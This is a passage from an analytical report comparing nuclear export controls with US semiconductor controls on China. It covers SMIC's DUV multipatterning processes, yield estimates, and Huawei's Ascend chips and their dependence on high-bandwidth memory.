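Dependence could also deter a state because a country under American protection has less need of its own bomb. Kroenig's study found some evidence of this, since states allied with a nuclear power were less likely to acquire weapons in two of the three models that tested it. But the United States was already protecting allies in the 1950s, so protection alone does not explain a decline that began in the late 1970s.

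The NSG published its first guidelines in 1978, just as American sanctions became more credible. Julia Macdonald, a contributor to the review symposium by Saunders and colleagues, says this timing makes the effects of American policy hard to separate from those of other changes. A government that expected sanctions also had reason to expect that nobody would sell it a reprocessing plant. Either expectation could have stopped it from starting a programme, so some of the success that Miller attributes to sanctions may be due to technology denial.

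### Supply as a reward

Exporters can also use nuclear technology to win promises from buyers. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, notes that after India's 1974 test most major suppliers would help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. Her case studies indicate that the offer of nuclear technology persuaded some governments to join these agreements, especially the NPT. Membership made a later weapons programme harder, because the state would have to break a treaty as well as build a bomb.

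Gibbons presents this as a correction to research that links nuclear assistance with weapons programmes. But her finding is compatible with Kroenig's because they cover different goods. A supplier can offer a power reactor in return for treaty membership and still refuse to sell an enrichment plant. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a civilian nuclear programme increases a state's technical capacity to build weapons but also makes other countries more likely to detect a secret weapons programme alongside it.

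It is less clear how many bombs the bargain prevented. The states most willing to give up the option of a bomb may have been those that wanted it least, which is the selection problem again. Some states, such as Iraq, joined and then cheated. The bargain still matters for judging denial, because a refusal puts more pressure on a state that can see what it would gain by accepting the conditions. The NSG weakened that incentive in 2008 by opening nuclear trade to India without requiring it to join the NPT.

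### Competition among suppliers

Refusals and conditions don't work if the buyer can go elsewhere. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe argues that this is the main reason nuclear weapons spread quickly in some periods and slowly in others. Sellers fear losing customers to rivals, so they offer better technology and looser conditions. A buyer that can play four of ten suppliers against one another at a time has 210 combinations to choose from. Even a buyer negotiating with a single supplier benefits, because the supplier knows the buyer has other options.

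In her theory, only great powers can restrain this competition, by pressing suppliers to withhold the most dangerous technology and put safeguards on the rest. This works best with one great power, less well with two and worst with several. Intense rivalry between great powers makes it harder.

The number of new nuclear states fits her theory. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, about one every four years, when the superpowers were mostly too hostile to cooperate. Two did so between 1975 and 1990, about one every eight years, after relations had improved. In the 24 years from 1991 to 2014, when the United States was dominant, only one state acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa gave them up.

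Andrew Coe, another contributor to the symposium, argues that the superpowers had a shared reason to cooperate in opposing all new nuclear states. In his account, if the United States had let its friends acquire nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have done the same for its own. Both would have lost influence over their allies, and neither would have gained much advantage.

Gheorghe's account also weakens Hymans's argument about timing. Even if export control lists did not become strict until the 1990s, a great power could pressure a supplier long before then, as the United States did with France over Pakistan's reprocessing plant.

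Still, three periods are very few for testing a theory, and several others could explain the same decline. Later projects may have been badly managed, American sanctions may have frightened off dependent states, or the NPT may have won over most of the countries that could build a bomb. A better test may come as the world moves towards several great powers. Gheorghe expects more states to seek nuclear weapons successfully as that happens, which a theory based on management would not predict.

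### Delay, deterrence and domestic effort

The studies agree most on the point that controls delay nuclear programmes. Kroenig finds that help makes success more likely in any given year, Hymans accepts that controls explain part of the slowdown, and even Kemp thinks that they slow a state down. None of them provides a reliable number of years. The delay from controls could exceed the ten-year increase in Hymans's averages, even though bad management accounts for some of that increase. Easier technology should have brought the average below seven years, so the forces slowing these projects may together have added more than ten. The averages also leave out every project that failed.

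The evidence that governments were deterred from starting programmes is weaker, though deterrence may have prevented more bombs than delay did. Kemp's history offers some indirect support. If many countries could have built centrifuges, and most of those that did stopped short of a weapon, something other than technical difficulty held them back. Kemp credits strong ties with countries such as the United States, which is close to Miller's explanation. But nobody can count the programmes that governments decided not to start, and estimates depend on a judgement about what each government wanted.

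Domestic effort in response to denial is the least well measured of the three. Kroenig records whether a state acquired a weapon, Miller whether it started a programme, and Hymans how long it took. None of these outcomes shows whether a refusal led a government to spend more or hire more engineers. Petrovics (2021) similarly argues in *The Right Tool* that research that sorts policies into successes and failures overlooks the perverse reactions those policies can provoke.

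The clearest example of such a reaction followed an attack rather than a refusal to supply technology. Hymans writes that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, Saddam moved from vague intentions to a dedicated weapons project and released his best nuclear scientist from house arrest to lead it. An embargo might provoke a weaker reaction, or none. The 13 countries that built enrichment plants without outside help made a domestic effort, but some may have preferred independence from the start. The study of American export restrictions on China could measure effort by firms' research spending and patents. Effort is harder to measure in weapons programmes, which rarely publish their budgets and do not patent their centrifuges.

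## SMIC and advanced chips without the newest machines

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai, is China's largest foundry. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) ranks it third in the world by revenue in late 2025, after TSMC and Samsung. SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class chips since 2021 without an EUV machine, but its best process fits only half as many transistors into the same area as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Export controls explain only part of this gap, because SMIC was already about four years behind TSMC when technology denial began.

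### What suppliers withheld and what they still sold

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the sale the next year. Later measures gradually restricted older equipment.

| Date | Measure | What SMIC could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands blocks the EUV sale | Every DUV machine |
| December 2020 | The United States puts SMIC on the Entity List and generally refuses equipment needed only for chips of 10 nm or finer | Most other American equipment, under licence |
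| October 2022 | The United States restricts equipment and technical support for any Chinese factory making logic chips of about 14 nm or finer | Dutch and Japanese machines |
| July and September 2023 | Japan, then the Netherlands, requires licences for advanced equipment, including ASML's best DUV machines | ASML's older NXT:1980, and some better models until the end of the year |
| 2024 | The Netherlands extends licensing to the NXT:1980, and the United States restricts more types of equipment | Equipment for factories making older kinds of chips |

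SMIC could therefore buy ASML's best DUV machines for about four years after it lost access to EUV. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Japan and the Netherlands often matched American controls six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies used the time to order years' worth of equipment.

The rules also depend on what a factory makes, although the same machine can often make both older and advanced chips. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues found that ASML could still ship the NXT:1980 to China, even to some SMIC sites, and that the machine was "perfectly capable" of 7 nm-class work. The Dutch technology news site IO+, in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026.

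Stockpiled machines still need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers. Without servicing, yields would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China. The Dutch government rejected the proposal in November 2026. Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on servicing could reduce output from machines that SMIC already owns.

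### How DUV machines print 7 nm-class chips

DUV machines of the kind SMIC uses print with 193-nanometre light. In immersion machines, a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image, as Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres.

An immersion DUV machine can print parallel lines about 80 nm apart, measured centre to centre, in a single exposure. "7 nanometre" is a trade label, and no part of such a chip has to measure 7 nm. But the chip's tightest lines are 30 to 40 nm apart, too close to print in one exposure.

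Multipatterning solves this problem. In the version SMIC appears to use most, engineers print a coarse pattern of lines and coat the sides of each line with a thin film. They then remove the original lines, which leaves two narrow lines of film in place of each wide one. Repeating the process turns two lines into four. The new lines run unbroken across the pattern, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them where they should end.

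N+3 is SMIC's newest process in mass production. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip made with it. They found transistor fins, the thin ridges that carry current, about 32 nm apart, which is consistent with SMIC splitting a 128 nm pattern into four (quadruple patterning). The lowest layer of wiring, with lines 32.5 nm apart, also appears to need quadruple patterning, while the two layers above it need double. TSMC's N6, which has similar density, needs no more than double patterning for its wiring.

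Each extra pass takes machine time. Suppose a factory's lithography machines can make 3 million exposures a month. The factory can process 50,000 wafers at 60 exposures each, but only 40,000 at 75. It must also pay for more masks (the stencils that carry the pattern), more film and more etching. If each extra exposure and the steps around it take a day and a half, the 15 extra exposures add about three weeks to the time a wafer spends in the factory. Engineers then wait longer to learn whether a change has worked, so yields improve more slowly.

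The extra steps also damage some chips. Each pass must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reports that every added step makes the lines rougher and defects more likely.

A foundry can make 7 nm chips without EUV. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV multipatterning and introduced EUV only in a later version, N7+, so SMIC was following a route that TSMC had shown to work. Lacking EUV is a bigger handicap at more advanced nodes, where TSMC switched to EUV for the hardest layers.

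### Why large chips suffer most

A simple formula links defects to yield. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, then

yield = exp(−area × defect density).

At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a 665 mm² die has 1.33 defects on average, and about 26% of such dies have none. A 400 mm² die has 0.8 on average, and about 45% have none. The table also covers a phone processor and two other defect densities.

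| Defects per cm² | Phone processor, 140 mm² | AI die, 400 mm² | AI die, 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 30% | 14% |

Huawei cut the processor dies in its Ascend AI chips from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm² between 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield, because SMIC was taking over work that TSMC had done. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 21 of the larger dies would work, or about 64 of the smaller, so the smaller design would yield about 80% more working silicon area per wafer.

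Multipatterning reduces yield proportionally more for large dies than for small ones. If the extra passes raised the defect density from 0.2 to 0.25, the phone processor's yield would fall from 76% to 70%, a loss of about one working chip in 14. The 665 mm² die's yield would fall from 26% to 19%, a loss of more than one in four.

SMIC does not publish its yields on these processes, so outsiders have to estimate them. Patel and colleagues call its 7 nm-class yields "poor" and lower than TSMC's or Intel's. They think this is one reason SMIC had been giving most of its advanced capacity to small phone processors. 3DTested reports that an analyst at the teardown firm TechInsights expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges". Epoch AI assumes, as an example, that 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² phone chip are good. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and yields of about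 35% and 18% for the two AI dies. The formula is somewhat pessimistic, because designers can include spare circuits and sell chips with the faulty parts switched off.

Cycle time, the time a wafer takes to pass through the factory, is even less certain. Epoch AI's model of Huawei's production assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip, but this assumption is about memory supply and packaging, not SMIC's factories.

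### SMIC's processes against TSMC's

SMIC's first 7 nm-class chips, made with a process called N+1, were small and simple, and went into bitcoin-mining machines in 2021. In 2023, Huawei sold a phone with a processor that was harder to make, the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC produced with the second version of the process, N+2. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's 7 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the third version, N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030, which went on sale in late 2025.

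| Milestone | TSMC | SMIC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm or 16 nm chips | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| First 7 nm-class chips | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years |
| 7 nm-class processor in a leading phone | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |
| About 110 million transistors per mm² | 2020 (N6) | 2025 (N+3) | 5 years |
| About 138 million transistors per mm² | 2020 (N5) | 2028, forecast (N+4) | 8 years |

Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on SMIC's N+3, slightly more than the 107.7 million on TSMC's N6. SMIC therefore matched the density of a process that uses some EUV. But Epoch AI puts TSMC's newer N3P process at about 224 million.

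SMIC looks closer to its rivals in transistor density than in chip performance. Ahmad and Wagner found that the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's process.

SMIC's next steps look harder. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+4 could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's N5, but would need quadruple patterning on more layers. They expect the move to take longer and leave less room for error than the last one. Epoch AI thinks N+4 will probably appear in a Huawei AI chip due in late 2028, when TSMC plans to be making 1.6 nm-class chips. After that, Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC might reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, at much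 greater expense.

### How many wafers China can process

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, according to TrendForce, put China's output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers. Its sources said the country aimed for 100,000 within one or two years, and some mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030.

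The lower figure is all the more surprising because it covers all of China, while the higher one covers only SMIC. The higher figure may measure capacity, the amount installed machines could process, while the lower one measures actual output, which is smaller while engineers are still tuning new production lines. If that explains the gap, much of the equipment SMIC bought was not yet producing chips in early 2026.

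The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports that SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and that its revenue rose 33.9% from a year earlier, to $3.19 billion. Both figures include older kinds of chips, which SMIC makes in far larger quantities, so they don't measure its advanced chip production.

SMIC is also no longer the only Chinese company that matters in advanced chipmaking. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong. Huawei is building its own factories, which by some accounts could together outproduce SMIC. Restrictions that name SMIC will therefore become somewhat less effective, though all these factories still need lithography machines.

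### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

According to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, the Chinese companies ACM Research, AMEC and Naura make world-class machines for depositing films, etching, cleaning, and oxidising silicon, and Chinese factories use them in volume. Because SMIC lacks EUV, it relies on multipatterning, which repeats the deposition and etching steps many times and so increases demand for the machines that China makes best.

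Lithography is the main gap. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, mass-produces "dry" machines, which lack the layer of water that lets other machines print finer patterns. SMEE told the state newspaper Global Times that customers had processed more than 10 million wafers with them (*China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*). They can print older chips and the wide upper wiring of advanced ones, but not the fine lower layers of advanced chips.

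SMEE also claims that more than 90% of the key components in these systems are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). This percentage is a weak measure of independence, since a machine that lacks one imported part may not work.

Immersion machines are the more important test because SMIC needs them for 7 nm-class chips. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that production had begun in China by July 2026. Two sources told the news site The Information that the first machines would go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT that year, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production only in the mid-2030s.

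The forecasters could still be right despite this news, because building a first machine is not the same as producing machines at commercial scale. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts China's planned output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

The first machines may also be too inaccurate for SMIC's most advanced processes. They can reportedly print 28 nm-class features in one exposure, but multipatterning requires much more precise alignment. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nm. It also reports that Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need. A factory with a Chinese machine would still have to import the coating.

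China is further from a working EUV machine. Engineers in Shenzhen, some formerly at ASML, completed a prototype in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China’s Project Manhattan?* The prototype had generated EUV light but made no chips, and precision optics remained a major problem. Officials were aiming for working chips between 2028 and 2030. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to the Russian-language report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

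That autumn, Landau Flint, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University research and is backed by SMIC's investment arm, exhibited a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai. One of its models produces just over 15 watts of EUV light, while commercial machines need hundreds. Company staff said that series production was three to five years away, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). If they are right, the light source will not be ready before about 2029, and a complete machine also needs mirrors, stages and long testing.

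An analyst at the bank UBS likened China's lithography to ASML's in 2004. TSMC did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019, 15 years later, so at ASML's pace China would reach that stage around 2040. China should be faster, because it knows the method works and has hired people who have done it before. Epoch AI expects Chinese lithography to make a difference only after 2030, which seems more realistic than the official target. That target has hardly moved since China's 2015 roadmap. Denial has probably added money and urgency to this work, but it has not brought the planned date forward.

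### The older lag and the added delay

SMIC's lag at 7 nm mostly predates the controls. SMIC was four years behind TSMC at 14 nm in 2019, and three years behind when it made its first 7 nm-class chips in 2021. The blocked EUV sale cannot explain that lag, because TSMC had not needed EUV for its first 7 nm chips either. The Entity List may have slowed SMIC's move from mining chips to phone processors, but SMIC already owned or could still buy the main machines, and it also had to learn a difficult process.

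The controls matter more at the next generation. Had SMIC stayed four years behind TSMC, it would have matched the N5 process in 2024. If N+4 arrives in 2028 as forecast, the controls will have delayed SMIC by about four years. But SMIC might have fallen further behind even with EUV machines. Intel could buy them freely and still did not sell processors made with them until the end of 2023, four years after TSMC. If SMIC's lag had grown to six years, it would have reached N5's density in 2026, and the delay would be two years. For anything finer, the delay is still growing, because SMIC has no date for an EUV machine of its own.

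Denial also helped SMIC. Until 2020 Huawei bought its best chips from TSMC, and it would probably have kept doing so. When the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, SMIC gained China's most demanding chip designer as a customer and a partner in improving yields. Without Huawei's orders, SMIC might have had little reason to make 7 nm-class phone processors by 2023. Denial may therefore have delayed SMIC by less than two years.

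Huawei lost more time than SMIC did. In 2020 it was selling phones with processors made on TSMC's N5, but its 2025 phones used a less dense process. On current forecasts, Huawei will match the density of its 2020 chips again in 2028, eight years after it lost access to TSMC.

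## Huawei's Ascend chips and the memory they need

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. That August, Huawei released the Ascend 910, an AI chip it designed and TSMC made. The 910 was rated at 256 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, about twice as many as the V100, Nvidia's best chip at the time. In 2020 the United States applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule to Huawei's chips, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. Six years later, Huawei's newest AI chip has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei also can't make enough chips to meet demand, mainly because China produces very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

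### The Ascend line and its foreign parts

Huawei's next AI chip, the 910B, reached customers in 2023. SMIC could not yet make the processor die in large numbers, so Huawei also obtained dies from TSMC through an intermediary, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI identifies the intermediary as Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, and puts the purchases at about $500 million. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million TSMC dies.

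TSMC's 2.9 million dies were enough for all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, even if Huawei lost a fifth of them in packaging. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were the newer 910C. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so Huawei needed roughly 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. It also used some SMIC dies, which left part of the TSMC stock for 2026.

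The 910C's memory was also foreign. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix, South Korean companies that dominate HBM together with Micron of the United States. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC also made the network switches and server processors that Huawei installs around its AI chips. Huawei had indigenized the design of the 910C but not its most valuable components. China could therefore have made far fewer chips by itself than the 1.3 million Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025.

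The 950 series of 2026 depends more on Chinese suppliers. Huawei sells it in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory, because the two stages of answering a user need different memory speeds. In the first stage, prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and must read much of the model from memory again for each token. The 950PR is for prefill and moves 1.6 terabytes a second (TB/s) between memory and processor. The 950DT is for decode and training and moves 4 TB/s.

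Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses a cheaper, slower type of memory that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already produces in volume. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei calls the memory in both versions of the chip HBM. But it hasn't said where or how the memory is made, according to *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

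Huawei also seems to struggle with quality. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) found many variants of the 950 that differ in their number of working cores and amount of memory. They explain that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sorts both and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, whereas Nvidia sorts only its processors.

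The next generation may contain more foreign memory. Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of its earlier schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. If the report is right, Huawei has brought the 960DT forward by relying on memory it cannot legally buy.

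| Chip | On sale | Processor dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | 2019 | TSMC | Imported HBM |
| 910B | 2023 | SMIC and TSMC | Imported HBM |
| 910C | 2025 | TSMC and SMIC | Korean HBM |
| 950PR | Early 2026 | Mainly SMIC | Probably Chinese, not HBM |
| 950DT | Due late 2026 | Mainly SMIC | Chinese or smuggled HBM |
| 960DT | Due early 2027 | SMIC | Reportedly mostly Korean HBM |

### How the 950 compares with Nvidia's chips

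Chipmakers measure the speed of an AI chip in petaflops, or a thousand trillion operations a second. Chips run faster when they use fewer bits for each number, but the numbers are less precise. With 8-bit numbers, both versions of the 950 reach 1 petaflops, against nearly 2 for the H100. With 4-bit numbers, which the H100 doesn't support, the 950 reaches 2 petaflops, so it can roughly match the H100's 8-bit speed on work that tolerates the lower precision.

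Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip, reaches 13.5 petaflops with 4-bit numbers. The table compares it with the 950DT. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. By September 2026 Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan for the 950DT, which *Huawei-Aktie*, a report on the German site finanzen.net, converts to about $37,300.

| Measure | 950DT | B300 | B300's advantage |
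|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, 4-bit (petaflops) | 2 | 13.5 | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| Petaflops per $1,000, 950DT at $20,000 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.4 times |
| Petaflops per $1,000, 950DT at $37,300 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 6.3 times |
| TB/s per $1,000, 950DT at $20,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | None |
| TB/s per $1,000, 950DT at $37,300 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.9 times |

Whether memory bandwidth or computing power is the better measure of a chip depends on how many users it serves at once. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), each stored in 4 bits, and so takes up 50 gigabytes. To write one token for one user, the chip must read all 50 gigabytes. The 950DT can do that 80 times a second and the B300 160 times. The B300's much greater computing power hardly helps, because the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.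 If the chip serves hundreds of users at once, each reading of the model produces a token for each of them. Computing power then becomes the limit, and the B300's lead grows.

At the price Epoch AI assumed, the 950DT offered as much bandwidth for the money as the B300. After Huawei raised the price, it offered less. The gap is wider in practice because Nvidia's software uses more of a chip's theoretical speed than Huawei's does. Buyers in China can't choose freely between the two, however, because Nvidia isn't allowed to sell them the B300.

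The prices of Huawei's chips show how scarce fast memory has become. The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor dies, but the 950DT costs about three times as much. The older 910C sells for more than 110,000 yuan, while the 950PR, which has half its bandwidth, sells for just over 80,000.

### The HBM controls and the stockpile

On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on sales of HBM to China and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. American officials and the press had already been discussing such a rule for months. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. Including earlier shipments and those from other suppliers, China accumulated about 13 million stacks.

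A 910C needs eight stacks, so that one month's shipments were enough for 875,000 chips, more than Huawei sold in all of 2025. An immediate ban would have cut the stockpile by more than half. The delay in enforcing the rule probably gave Huawei about a year of production.

China's negotiators apparently also see memory as the main constraint. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025 they asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Governments don't always reveal their real priorities in negotiations, but this request fits the evidence from chip prices.

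HBM is difficult to make because the manufacturer must thin ordinary memory chips, drill thousands of tiny vertical connections through them and stack eight or more without breaking any. China is strong at making the ordinary memory, called DRAM. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and each of its three factories can process around 100,000 wafers a month. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* finds that no Chinese company can yet produce HBM in volume.

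CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation, at the end of 2026. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, another Reuters report, says that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's chips were usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. SK Hynix began mass production of HBM3 in 2022 and of HBM3E in 2024, so CXMT is two years behind judging by the chip's label, or four judging by its performance.

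CXMT started work on HBM3E as early as 2024, so some of this effort began before the controls. The controls have since given CXMT customers who will accept poor yields and high prices, but they also restrict some of the machines it needs. Another obstacle is that ordinary memory has become extremely profitable. CXMT's gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026, and it gives up some of that profit whenever it switches a wafer to HBM, a product that mostly fails inspection.

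Huawei is also designing its own HBM. It will present a version in February 2027 with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current standard, HBM4. But unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026) points out that Huawei has not disclosed the speed of each connection, so outsiders cannot calculate the total bandwidth. Huawei has also given no production date, capacity or yield.

### How many chips Huawei can make in 2026

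Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, based on how many chips each source of memory can support. It then converts the chips to H100-equivalents, each equal to the on-paper computing power of one H100. The breakdown in the last column is calculated from Epoch AI's conversion rates and total.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
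| Chinese memory other than HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Korean stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

To estimate the stockpile, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks. At 16 gigabytes each, those would hold about 166 million gigabytes. The chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million gigabytes, including losses in packaging. The remaining 45 million could supply about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025.

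A 950 counts as about half an H100, and the older 910C as nearly 0.8 of one. The 910C rates higher because it contains much more silicon and because Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed, since it can't process 8-bit numbers directly. Because the oldest chips, which have foreign memory and partly foreign dies, each count for more, chips with foreign memory make up 34% of Huawei's units but 43% of its computing power by this measure.

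Nvidia's 2026 output is about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s in computing power. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, which together provide less than 4% as much computing power.

The estimate's ratio of Huawei's total to Nvidia's is much more reliable than its breakdown by source. The 950PR figure is what Huawei reportedly planned to ship. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from two distributors' revenue and an assumed price. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic, since CXMT is now known to have started HBM3E so late, unless it was already making an older type in quantity. But if none of those 240,000 appeared in 2026, Huawei's total would still be 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's instead of 3.8%.

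Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. That leaves only the 240,000 950DTs, and Nvidia's lead grows from about 26 times to nearly 200. Two factors multiply to produce this gap:

- Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM.
- Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much computing power for each gigabyte of memory.

If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, it would still produce only a little over a third as much computing power. Epoch AI expects CXMT's expansion to narrow the memory gap by 2028, when Nvidia would have 11 times as much HBM as Huawei. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times. Nvidia would then produce about 100 times as much computing power overall, and better processors would help Huawei nearly as much as more memory. If so, the HBM controls will matter less each year, and the lithography controls, which keep SMIC's processors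 behind, will matter more.

The 200-fold gap exaggerates China's dependence in one respect, because it leaves out the 950PR. If that chip uses Chinese memory, China's own memory industry can support about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and Nvidia's total is about 46 times that.

### Plenty of dies, too little memory

Patel and colleagues are more optimistic than Epoch AI about China's ability to make processor dies. In September 2025, they thought SMIC could produce enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs. They wrote that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM. They dismissed a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips a year as far too low.

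Some of their die estimates look too high. They say that at most 20,000 wafers a month would yield "millions" of Ascend dies a month. But a wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million even if none were defective. If about a quarter of the dies work, that leaves roughly 400,000 a month, enough for 2.5 million 910Cs a year. Producing their 5 million a year would take about 40,000 wafers a month, more than twice Nikkei's figure for all of China in early 2026.

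Their main conclusion still holds. At 50 to 64 good dies per wafer, making all the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take only 3,000 to 4,000 wafers a month. Even if Nikkei's figure is right, and SMIC also has to make phone processors, China probably has enough capacity for Huawei's dies, but it doesn't have enough memory to go with them.

The two groups disagree far more about finished chips, about which Epoch AI is more optimistic. Patel and colleagues forecast no more than 300,000 Ascends in 2026 if there is no further smuggling.

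| Source of memory for 2026 | Patel and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 250,000 to 300,000 chips | 240,000 chips |
| Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | None | 510,000 chips |
| Other memory | None | 750,000 chips |

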